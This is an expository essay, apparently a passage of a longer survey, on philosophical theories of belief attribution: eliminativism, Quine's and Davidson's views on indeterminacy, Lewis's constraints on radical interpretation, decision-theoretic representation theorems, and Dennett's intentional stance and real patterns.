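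His critics answer that nobody uses beliefs and desires to explain why we sleep, so their failure to explain it hardly counts against them. They also point to how well we predict one another. If Ahmed says he will meet us at the station at six, he usually does. Successful prediction doesn't prove a theory true, since astronomers who followed Ptolemy predicted eclipses while believing that the sun went round the earth. But whoever replaces the theory still has to explain why it worked, and Churchland could only point to a neuroscience that didn't yet exist.

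Churchland and Quine object to belief reports for different reasons. For Churchland, "Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge" is false in the same way as "Burning wood gives off phlogiston". Each has a truth condition that the world doesn't meet. So although Churchland denies that anyone has beliefs, he is closer to Brentano than to Quine in treating belief reports as definite enough to be false. If Churchland is right, it is true that Sydney doesn't believe there is beer in the fridge. On Quine's view, where there is no fact about whether somebody believes something, denying the belief is no more correct than affirming it.

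In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a conditional argument for eliminativism, based on neural networks. They took folk psychology to require that beliefs be separate states, each of which can affect what a person does while the others have no effect. Suppose Alice has two reasons for going to her office, to read her e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either would have been enough. We still think she might have gone on this occasion only because of the e-mail, and they argued that this makes sense only if her beliefs are separate in this way.

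They then trained a small network to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, and it learned sixteen sentences. The network stored what it had learned in the strengths of the connections between units, and nearly every connection contributed to nearly every answer. They could find no part that stored only the information that dogs have fur. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, its connection strengths were quite different, and the two networks shared no obvious physical feature that might count as believing that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, but they did not claim that it does work like this.

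One reply, from Andy Clark and others, is that we should look for beliefs in a network's activity rather than in its connections. A network may have no separate connections for each belief and still have distinct patterns of activity when it processes different sentences, and these patterns could be what we describe when we talk about beliefs.

Others deny that beliefs have to be separate states. On Schwitzgebel's account, Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge if she has enough of the right dispositions, however her brain produces them. Quine and Davidson wouldn't have been troubled by the comparison between the two networks either, since they didn't expect everyone who believes that dogs have fur to share a neural feature. Alice's case is harder for them to explain. It seems that she may have got up for one reason rather than the other, and we can't find out which by asking what she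 would have done without the e-mail, since she might have gone to see her assistant anyway.

### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

A common objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. Anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs presumably believes it, and in that case there is at least one belief.

Churchland answered with a parody. Vitalists held that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. Churchland's vitalist tells a critic: "If there were no vital spirit, you would be dead and your words would be mere noise." This reply assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which the critic denies. Similarly, the idea that assertion requires belief is part of folk psychology, so we can't use it to defend folk psychology.

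Quine had made a similar move in *Word and Object*. He argued that introspection is a way of witnessing our own bodily states, but admitted that "witnessing" was a mental word. He said this didn't matter because his argument was meant for people who believe in mental states, and physicalists had no need of it. We can use an opponent's terms to show that they lead to trouble.

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker thought the parody didn't settle the matter. In *Saving Belief* (1987) she argued that eliminativists threaten to commit "cognitive suicide". If there are no beliefs, they need some other way to distinguish an assertion from a noise and a lie from an honest mistake. They also want us to accept eliminativism for good reasons, and it is unclear what that could mean for people who never believe anything. Opponents of vitalism can now explain what makes something alive, but eliminativists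 have no comparable account of assertion. This gap is serious, but it doesn't show that eliminativists contradict themselves.

Quine was less exposed to Baker's objection, since his double standard let him still say that he believed his own theory. He also had a partial substitute for belief, since in the Stanford lectures he proposed to study what people are prepared to assent to. He thought assent was an imperfect guide to belief but close enough for his purposes. This substitute depends on his account of assent, so George's doubts about that account apply here too.

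Paul Boghossian's "The Status of Content" (1990) contains a more rigorous version of the objection, against anyone who denies that thoughts and sentences have contents. Suppose we say that every statement of the form "Sentence S has the truth condition that p" is false. A sentence is false only if it has a truth condition that isn't met. So if no sentence has a truth condition, none is false, including the statements we meant to reject.

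A sceptic can deny that there are beliefs and still hold that sentences are true or false, by siding with Sellars against Chisholm and explaining language before thought.

Boghossian also argued against a view closer to Quine's, that statements about content are neither true nor false because they don't state facts:

1. Statements about a sentence's truth condition don't state facts.
2. Whether a sentence is true depends on its truth condition and on how the world is.
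3. So statements that a sentence is true don't state facts either.
4. But to say that some statements don't state facts is to distinguish sentences that can really be true from those that can't, and this requires facts about truth.

The last two steps conflict, so Boghossian concluded that the view is incoherent.

Quine could reject the fourth step. In *Pursuit of Truth* he holds that to call "Snow is white" true is just to say that snow is white, so he doesn't think of truth as a property that only factual sentences can have. So he can't use truth to explain what is wrong with a belief report, since it is equally trivial that "Geraldine believes that Adam smokes marijuana" is true if and only if Geraldine believes that Adam smokes marijuana. He relies instead on whether the physical facts settle the matter, a test he can state without mentioning truth conditions. He isn't contradicting himself,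 but the test will persuade only those who already agree that all facts are physical.

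## Can a belief report be true if rival interpretations fit the person equally well?

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whom Quine strongly influenced, accepted that more than one interpretation may fit everything a person says and does. He still thought that many statements about people's beliefs are true because people have those beliefs. In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, he compares the choice between interpretations to the choice between pounds and kilos. A box's weight is no less real because we can give it as either 8 pounds or about 3.6 kilos.

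### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson took over Quine's problem of understanding a wholly unfamiliar language and called it radical interpretation. According to his *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the evidence can't include a detailed account of what the speaker believes. The interpreter therefore has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of his sentences at the same time.

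Suppose a man looks out at a downpour and says "Yağmur yağıyor". If we knew what belief he was expressing, we could tell what his sentence meant, and vice versa. But we know only that he holds the sentence true. It may mean that it is raining, in which case he is right, or that the sun is shining, in which case he is badly mistaken about the weather.

Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, say that Davidson's solution is to hold one of the two factors steady. We assume that the man is mostly right about obvious things such as rain, and use that assumption to work out what he means. Once we understand a good many of his sentences, we can decide that he is wrong about some things. This method follows the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should interpret a speaker as largely rational and largely right. Davidson wanted a theory that finds the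 speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as the interpreter judges what is true and good.

Davidson thought interpreters must be charitable because nobody could have beliefs that were mostly false. What a belief is about depends on its connections with other beliefs and with the believer's surroundings. If someone were wrong about whether rain is wet, falls and comes from clouds, we would have little reason to say that his beliefs were about rain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* quotes Davidson's slogan that "belief is in its nature veridical".

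Davidson expected to settle more than Quine had. He thought Quine's method for finding "not" and "and" would also work for "every", "some" and devices that function as pronouns. He also wanted the interpreter to notice how far a speaker treats one sentence as evidence for another, which helps in interpreting sentences that observation doesn't settle directly. Some indeterminacy would remain about what single words refer to, and wherever a difference in belief or a difference in meaning would explain a disagreement equally well.

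### Pounds, kilos and degrees

On the usual interpretation of "Rome is a city in Italy", "Rome" refers to Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to Italian cities. Davidson describes a rival interpretation in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. This shift is one of Quine's proxy functions, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances under both interpretations, and Davidson agreed that no evidence could favour either.

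When we weigh a box, we relate it to a number, which belongs to our system for keeping track of weights, not to the box. Similarly, when we say that Agnes believes that Rome is a city in Italy, we relate her to a sentence of ours, which needn't be anywhere in her mind. Two different sentences may therefore record the same state of Agnes, just as 8 pounds and 3.6 kilograms record the same weight. Davidson concluded that the rival interpretations aren't really incompatible, so we needn't ask which gives her real belief. But we have to keep to one scheme of interpretation. If we took "Rome" to refer to the place 100 miles south of Rome but left the meaning of "is a city in Italy" unchanged, we would turn a truth into a falsehood.

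Agnes may object that she knows she means Rome and not some other place to the south. Davidson agrees that she knows this, but it shows only that she can't swap "Rome" and "the area 100 miles south of Rome" in her own language, and the rival interpretation doesn't let her swap them either.

We can use temperature to test how far the comparison holds. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32, so 10 degrees becomes 50, 20 becomes 68 and 30 becomes 86. This rule helps us separate facts about the weather from features of the scale. When the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius number doubles but the Fahrenheit number doesn't, so it isn't a fact that the weather became "twice as warm". But the rises from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal on both scales.

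We can convert one interpretation of "Rome" into the other by shifting what every word refers to by 100 miles, without changing the truth condition of any sentence. We only have to give up the idea that there is a fact about what each word refers to on its own.

Davidson's other example fits the comparison less well. He often disagreed with people about whether something was green or blue, always over the same range of shades. Suppose he calls a turquoise vase green and everyone else calls it blue. Either he is wrong about its colour, or he uses "green" slightly differently from other people. Davidson thought there might be no way to decide, because we can adjust the rest of the interpretation to suit either account.

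But if Davidson is wrong about the vase's colour, he has a false belief, and if he merely uses the colour word differently, his belief is true. Converting a correct temperature reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes it false. To keep the comparison with temperature scales, we would have to say that "Davidson is wrong about the vase" corresponds to no fact, like "twice as warm". That is acceptable for a vase, but it would matter more if a jury wanted to know whether a witness was mistaken about the colour of a car. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that critics have doubted whether Davidson's indeterminacy is as superficial as he sometimes suggests.

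Davidson himself called the comparison "imperfect in an essential respect", though for a different reason. Two people can agree on how numbers work before they weigh anything, but they can't agree on what their sentences mean without already interpreting each other.

### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked the broader question of how all the physical facts about a man called Karl (not Chisholm's German speaker) determine what he believes, wants and means. These facts include his whole history and how he would respond if things were different. Lewis wasn't asking how anyone could find out what Karl believes, wants or means. He assumed that two people who were physically exactly alike couldn't differ in their beliefs, so anything that the physical facts leave open is indeterminate. As Chalmers points out, Davidson's interpreter has much less to work with, only the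 facts about behaviour.

Lewis proposed six constraints, which the right interpretation of Karl must satisfy as far as possible:

1. *Charity.* Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have believed and wanted if we had lived his life. He may make mistakes that we would have made on his evidence, and he may have learned to like raw eel.
2. *Rationalization.* His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
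3. *Truthfulness.* If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants to say it only when there is a lion, and he believes there is one when he hears other people say it.
4. *Generativity.* A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of all his sentences.
5. *Manifestation.* He is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to hide it.
6. *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

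Lewis thought Davidson concentrated too much on what people say. He preferred to begin with everything a person does, treating speech like any other bodily movement, and to work out the person's beliefs and desires before the meanings of their words. He suggested that Davidson's problem might have many solutions even if the full set of constraints on interpretation allowed few.

Lewis still expected some indeterminacy. He granted that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of the words in them. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint, and then several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations that satisfied every constraint could differ about what Karl believes or wants. To anyone who proved that the known constraints allowed this, he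 replied that "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and didn't argue for it.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, regretted having stated the problem as if Karl were the only one of his kind. In the 1980s he also proposed a constraint that relies on some properties being more natural than others. Being a city, for example, is more natural than being an area 100 miles south of a city, and being green is more natural than being green until 2100 and blue afterwards. Lewis thought that, other things being equal, people's words and thoughts are about the more natural properties. This rules out the strange interpretation of "Rome". It also rules out saying that Karl believes grass is green until 2100 and blue afterwards, although nothing he has done so far counts against it.

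This constraint resembles the preference for simple translations that Quine regarded as merely convenient. Lewis held that naturalness is an objective feature of properties, so it doesn't depend on what an interpreter finds convenient. Someone who shares Quine's doubts will still ask why naturalness should determine what Karl is thinking about.

### A prize in the rain

Rationalization alone leaves many rival interpretations possible. For example, suppose Ahmed can choose between two tickets. One pays a prize if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays the same prize if it stays dry. He doesn't mind which he gets. The obvious interpretation is that he gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values the prize equally in either weather. If we call that value 1, each ticket is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him.

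But perhaps he gives rain a probability of 0.8, and any prize is worth only a quarter as much to him in the rain. The ticket for rain is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the ticket for dry weather is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so again he has no reason to prefer either.

Offering him other tickets doesn't help us choose between the interpretations. Suppose that, on the obvious interpretation, a ticket pays something worth *a* in the rain and something worth *b* in dry weather. Its expected value is then 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. On the rival interpretation it is 0.8 × 0.25*a* + 0.2*b*, or 0.2*a* + 0.2*b*. This is always 0.4 times as much, so both interpretations rank the tickets in the same order. The ranking stays the same if we give rain any probability *p* between 0 and 1, as long as we take prizes in the rain to be worth (1 − *p*)/*p* times what they are worth in dry weather.

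One interpretation of Ahmed gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, while the rival gives rain 0.8 and dry weather 0.2. No single rule can convert the first set of probabilities into the second, as a rule converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, because it would have to turn 0.5 into two different numbers. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes roughly this kind of test. Two accounts of a person's beliefs and desires are equivalent only if one rule converts all the degrees of belief and another, independent rule converts all the values. Multiplying every probability by 10 passes this test, but the trade-off in Ahmed's case doesn't. The two interpretations therefore describe different men who would buy the same tickets, though only one of them expects rain.

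### What the theorems prove

Decision theorists have proved several representation theorems about when preferences reveal beliefs. According to these theorems, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities such that she prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. One common condition is that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. Frank Ramsey gave an early theorem in "Truth and Probability", and Bradley (2004) argues in *Ramsey's representation theorem* that we should see it as a way of measuring partial belief.

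Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem applies to acts that have a consequence in each possible state of the world, as Ahmed's tickets do. It yields exactly one set of probabilities, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point, as with temperature scales. If Ahmed's preferences satisfy Savage's conditions, the theorem assigns rain a probability of 0.5, but only because Savage attaches utilities to consequences alone, so a prize must be worth the same whether or not it rains. The interpretation with 0.8 breaks this rule, and we can't tell from Ahmed's choices whether he obeys it.

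Treating "the prize in the rain" and "the prize in dry weather" as two different consequences creates a problem, because Savage requires preferences about acts that combine any consequence with any state, including an act that yields "the prize in the rain" on a dry day. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that such requirements are hard to meet even in a weaker, more recent version of the theorem. If Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, she must have preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether this happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It is hard to imagine what choice could reveal such a preference.

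Lewis and Davidson both relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't require impossible acts but leaves more undetermined. In general, preferences in this theory determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. For example, Karla might welcome the news that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London this winter, and also the same news with Copenhagen in place of London. Her preferences may satisfy all Jeffrey's conditions without determining which of the two she thinks more likely. They would determine this if she thought things could be good or bad without limit, but it would be strange to require that of everyone who has beliefs.

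This also affects Davidson's use of charity. He applied Jeffrey's theory to sentences to find out which ones a speaker holds true. Suppose one interpretation of Karla's preferences gives sentence A a probability of 0.6 and sentence B a probability of 0.4, and an equally good interpretation reverses the numbers. If holding a sentence true means giving it a probability above 0.5, she holds A true on the first interpretation and B on the second. To apply charity, we have to interpret the sentences she holds true so that they are true, but we don't know which sentences those are.

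Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that every existing theory either leaves too much open, requires too much of ordinary people, or relies on information that an interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts. James Joyce, for example, gets unique probabilities by adding facts about which of two things a person is more confident of. But these are facts about belief, which is what the interpreter was trying to discover.

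Lewis could answer that he never expected rationalization alone to determine what someone believes. If the prize is money, and Ahmed has read a forecast that gave rain an even chance, charity supports a credence of 0.5. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that to apply charity we must already know how Ahmed understood the forecast and what he believed before he read it. This would be a serious problem if we had to settle beliefs, desires and meanings one at a time, but Lewis also allowed his imaginary interpreter to try every complete set of them and see which sets satisfy the constraints, though nobody has shown that only one would.

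Even if we settled on 0.5, it wouldn't follow that Ahmed's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that the same preferences also fit beliefs that break these laws. Suppose we replace each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1. Certainty becomes 10, but rain and dry weather become 5.5 each and add up to 11 rather than 10, even though one or the other is certain to happen. To compensate, we suppose that Ahmed combines beliefs and values by an unusual rule, multiplying each value by his degree of belief and then subtracting the value. A ticket is then worth 5.5*a* − *a* + 5.5*b* − *b*, or 4.5*a* + 4.5*b*. This is nine times the usual figure, so he ranks all the tickets as before.

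Even if probabilities fit a person's choices, it therefore does not follow that they are his degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that representation theorems show what degrees of belief are. In Zynda's example, though, 0.5 always becomes 5.5, so the example passes the conversion test and may be only a change of scale.

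The possibility that Ahmed's attitude to risk hides what he believes is harder to dismiss. Suppose he believes in rain to degree 0.25 and in dry weather to degree 0.25, and his attitude to risk makes him act on the square root of each, which is 0.5. He would make all the same choices as someone who believed each to degree 0.5, but on the usual understanding of attitudes to risk, their psychologies would still differ.

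### Truth on every acceptable interpretation

On one proposal, a belief report is determinately true if every acceptable interpretation of the person makes it true, determinately false if every acceptable interpretation makes it false, and indeterminate otherwise. Some philosophers treat vague words the same way, so that a man is determinately tall if he counts as tall wherever we might reasonably draw the line.

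Suppose we accept both of the original interpretations of Ahmed, one on which he gives rain a probability of 0.5 and one on which he gives it 0.8. Then it is determinately true that he thinks it might rain and that rain is at least as likely as dry weather. It is indeterminate whether he thinks rain is *more* likely. So a belief report can be true despite rival interpretations, as long as they agree about it. Quine may be right that no fact makes one translation manual the correct one, but it doesn't follow that there are no facts about what people believe.

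The proposal has the odd consequence that "Either Ahmed thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, or he doesn't" is determinately true, because it is true on both interpretations, even though neither half is determinately true. People who accept the same result for "Either he is tall or he isn't" will probably not be troubled by this.

Davidson's comparison suggests another way a report could still be true. "It's 70 in here" is true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, but we don't call the temperature indeterminate, because the speaker has tacitly chosen a scale. We could likewise say that Agnes's word "Rome" refers to Rome, relative to our usual scheme. If we instead require truth on every acceptable interpretation, what her word refers to is indeterminate, unless Lewis's naturalness rules out the rival. Her belief that Rome is a city in Italy is less vulnerable, because both interpretations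 give her sentence the same truth condition. They therefore attribute the same belief to her, if beliefs with the same truth condition are the same belief.

### Who decides which interpretations are acceptable?

If we accept every interpretation that fits a person's movements, very little will be determinate. Sydney might open the fridge believing that it is empty, out of a passion for looking into empty fridges. Wilder, writing about language models, notes that we can explain any behaviour if we allow "sufficiently bizarre or disordered beliefs and preferences". We need a standard of what it is reasonable to believe and want, and it isn't obvious whose standard to use.

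Lewis began with our own opinion of what is acceptable. Against the complaint that this is only our opinion, he asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that three charitable people with different beliefs, desires and evidence will interpret Karla in three different ways. If each of them decides what is acceptable, the truth about Karla depends on who is interpreting her.

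Lewis had a better answer, which was to appeal to platitudes that everyone shares about how beliefs, desires, experience and behaviour are connected. He thought these platitudes define what we mean by "belief", so that someone who ignores them is no longer talking about beliefs. (Dennett looks instead to the patterns that help us predict what people do.)

Fodor and Lepore raise a problem for definitions of this kind, though their target is Dennett. Suppose the definition of "belief" requires that beliefs be mostly true. A creature could still have what they call "shmeliefs", which function as beliefs do and have the same truth conditions, but need not by definition be mostly true. If most of a man's shmeliefs were false, we would have to say that he had no beliefs, but there would still be facts about what he took to be the case.

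So defenders of charity need to explain why a mental state couldn't be about rain unless whoever had it was mostly right about such things. Davidson's explanation was that nothing could count as getting things right or wrong unless at least two creatures were responding to each other and to the same things around them. In his view there is no further standard for checking the interpretations that people give one another, just as there is none for checking whether the standard metre bar is a metre long. This may be too strong, since it implies that a creature that had never communicated with anyone could have no thoughts.

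Even without settling that dispute, we can often agree on which interpretations to reject. We all know that money is usually as useful on a wet day as on a dry one, so unless something in Ahmed's life explains why he would value it less in the rain, we have good reason to reject the interpretation with 0.8. But no platitude settles whether Davidson was wrong about the turquoise vase or merely used "green" in his own way. Lewis might say that we have missed a constraint. It would have to be one we already rely on when we interpret people, because if we invented a rule to break the tie, we would be deciding what to say about Davidson rather than finding out what he believed.

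## What is the intentional stance, and are the beliefs it finds real?

In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) judged an interpretation by how well it predicts what a person will do, whereas Lewis relied on shared platitudes. Dennett came to think that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable by someone who treats you as having them.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

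Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do next.

From the *physical stance*, we predict what the machine will do from its exact physical state and the laws of physics. In principle we could trace the whole process from our move to its printed reply, but there are too many variables to track. People mostly use this stance when something has gone wrong. *Intentional Systems* gives the example of predicting that the computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

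From the *design stance*, we ignore the circuits and assume that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. If we know the program, we can work out its reply to any move. Most of us take this stance towards alarm clocks. We can predict when one will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or if conditions such as extreme cold stop it from working as designed.

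From the *intentional stance*, we treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win. We predict that it will make a good move, given what it can tell about the position. If it would lose a rook by taking our knight, we predict that it won't take the knight. We don't need to know the program, but we run a greater risk of error because we assume that the programmers did their job well. Often we can't single out one move, but we can still rule out most of them, since a player usually has many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

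An *intentional system* is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way. At first Dennett left open whether an intentional system really has beliefs. Ten years later he thought it was hopeless to try to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it convenient to treat as having them.

### How to work out what something believes

Dennett sets out the method in four steps:

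1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

In the second step, we credit the system with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who spends an evening at a party could easily learn the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but she won't unless it interests her. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake.

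The basic desires are for food, comfort, survival, sex, entertainment and freedom from pain. We also attribute desires for whatever the system believes will help it get these. Language complicates this because stating a desire can make it more specific. A customer who has to order something may ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette when he would have been just as happy with three eggs. He then wants exactly what he ordered, though there may have been no fact about how many eggs he wanted before he spoke.

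We begin by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lower our estimate when we have to. The method works surprisingly well. Suppose we hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen, ask her husband whether he is really coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to make the same prediction by calculating the movements of all the particles involved, including those in another car, five miles away, that will make the driver brake. Our quick guess would look like magic to them. They can also check it without attributing beliefs to anyone, because it concerns only a vehicle, two bodies and a bottle.

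Dennett argues that Martians who managed without the intentional stance would miss something objective. This is his reply to the worry that we have beliefs only relative to observers as limited as we are. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of her fingers and vocal cords. But she could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and an observer who can't see what these ways have in common has missed a real pattern.

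Dennett concludes that predictability from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a true believer. On his view, to believe a particular proposition is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

This seems to count too many things as believers. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Unlike in Mrs Gardner's case, the intentional stance gives us no new predictions.

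### Patterns in dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used six small pictures, called frames, to try to explain what makes a pattern real. One program produced every frame by printing ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Each frame should therefore show five black squares, a pattern Dennett named bar code, but the program also added random errors, or noise. Frame D has very little noise. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and their bars are ragged but easy to see. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from dots scattered at random.

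Sending a frame to somebody dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. We can send frame D in fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the few dots that are exceptions. Frame F has so many exceptions that this method saves nothing. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than listing it item by item. Dennett adopts this idea and holds that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it.

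If a quarter of frame A's dots are the wrong colour, there are 225 exceptions. It takes ten bits to identify one dot among 900, so listing the exceptions would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the whole frame dot by dot. But there are only about 2^725 ways to choose 225 dots from 900. If we and the receiver agree on how to number these ways, we can send the number of the right one in about 725 bits and add a short description of the bars. This saves nearly a fifth of the 900 bits, so by Dennett's definition bar code really is present in frame A.

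A pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. If we rewrote the 900 bits as a string of letters and digits, the bars would still be there, but most of us would see only a jumble. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard.

### A chess player made of dots

Dots can also form patterns that change over time, as in the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised. The game uses a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, and otherwise it will be off. So a row of three on cells, with no others nearby, becomes a column of three. The end cells go off because each has only one neighbour on, and the cells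 above and below the middle one come on because each has three. At the next tick the column becomes a row again.

A glider is an arrangement of five cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one square away diagonally. The cells themselves only turn on and off and do not move. We can predict where the glider will be without working out what each cell does, though the prediction is a little risky because stray cells may get in the way.

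People have proved that gliders and similar objects could form a computer that could run any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-copying version would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across even if each cell were only a millimetre wide. To predict the computer's next chess move from the rule for cells, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If we realised that it was playing chess, we could look for a good move and probably predict the right one in our heads.

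Nothing in this world is hidden from us, since we know its only law and can see every cell. When we say that the player wants to save its rook, we are describing a pattern in the cells that makes an enormous amount of calculation unnecessary.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

The same data may contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. He is wrong only 5% of the time, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Jones makes up for his errors by placing more bets. Both get rich, so Dennett counts both patterns as real.

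He then has them interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most, but not all, of what she believes and wants. Suppose they predict a hundred of her choices, each between two options. They make the same prediction 86 times and are right in 80 of these cases. In the other 14, Jones and Brown are each right seven times, so each is right 87 times in total. If there is no way to tell in advance which of them will be right when they disagree, neither can improve by learning from the other.

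Brown and Jones may disagree about something momentous, as when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if she does, this doesn't establish that Brown's interpretation was the right one. Jones can treat the mistaken prediction as expected noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. There could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in her behaviour, and no deeper fact about which of them captures her real beliefs.

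This differs from the indeterminacy that Quine described. His rival translation manuals fit everything a speaker would ever say, while Jones and Brown each predict some of Ella's behaviour incorrectly. We can conclude that neither has found her real beliefs only if we assume that nothing matters except how well each predicts her behaviour overall.

Dennett admits that in Ella's last moments the evidence would come to favour Brown's interpretation. He thinks we could have used such details earlier only by leaving the intentional stance and studying how she works inside. But some of this evidence could be ordinary, such as a farewell letter. Jones could explain the letter away only by attributing more strange beliefs to Ella, and Dennett himself says we should reject an interpretation that needs too many of these. So his argument is more convincing about what Ella had thought of her life over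 the years than about what she intended when she pulled the trigger.

### Between Fodor and Churchland

Dennett calls his view "mild realism" and compares it with several others, including Fodor's much stronger realism. Fodor held that beliefs are sentences in a language of thought, written in the brain, and that slips and distractions partly obscure their effects. On this view, people resemble the first six frames, where a program really did print perfect bars before adding errors.

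Dennett showed another way sharp edges could arise by making a frame with dots clustered loosely around five centres, thinning out towards the sides. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a column at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly crisp bars appeared, though he had never told the program to print any. Similarly, beliefs may seem definite because we report them in words, even if brain activity is much less tidy. Dennett didn't claim to have refuted Fodor. In 1981 he had expected some version of the language of thought to be correct, but he insisted that there could be a real pattern in what people do without a matching one in their heads.

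Dennett is closer to Davidson, since both compare belief reports to measurements. But two thermometers with different scales never lead us to expect different weather, whereas Jones and Brown expect Ella to act differently. Dennett therefore thinks Davidson's comparison makes indeterminacy look more harmless than it is. He sees himself as following Quine, whose central point, as he understands it, was that a contest between two interpretations may never be settled.

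Dennett doesn't share Churchland's hopes for neuroscience. He grants that a complete account of the neurons would predict more, but thinks it might be too laborious for anyone to want to use. He also disagrees with the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thinks the pattern exists only in the mind of the observer. Dennett contrasts it with the patterns astrologers see in human affairs, which people have got rich by selling but never by betting on.

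### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Even a thermostat seems to have beliefs if the test is whether attributing them helps us predict its behavior. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) accepted this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He gave the thermostat only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. Its goal is to keep the room OK, and it has no belief about whether the heating is on.

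McCarthy thought that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Even when legitimate, such an attribution is hardly useful for a simple thermostat, but it is more useful when a larger system goes wrong. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold. In fact, another controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. McCarthy (1979), *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, compares counting the thermostat as a believer to counting 1 or 2 as a number, since we wouldn't leave out the small numbers just because they are less interesting.

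Dennett agreed in part, but thought that even three beliefs about a room might be too many, because the same device would control the water level if we connected it to a water tank. Suppose we give it the ability to see shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do, until we can't imagine it working anywhere but in a heated building. It then has beliefs about heat, though Dennett saw no point along the way at which real belief begins.

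In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposes a stricter condition, that we should attribute beliefs and desires only where they unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can explain this with one trigger and one movement, so we have no reason to mention what it wants. Another animal finds food by smell on one occasion and by sound on another, and gets it by running, swimming or climbing. No single mechanism explains all these occasions, but each time the animal does something likely to bring it food. On Bennett's view, having beliefs and desires is a matter of degree, but a thermostat has none.

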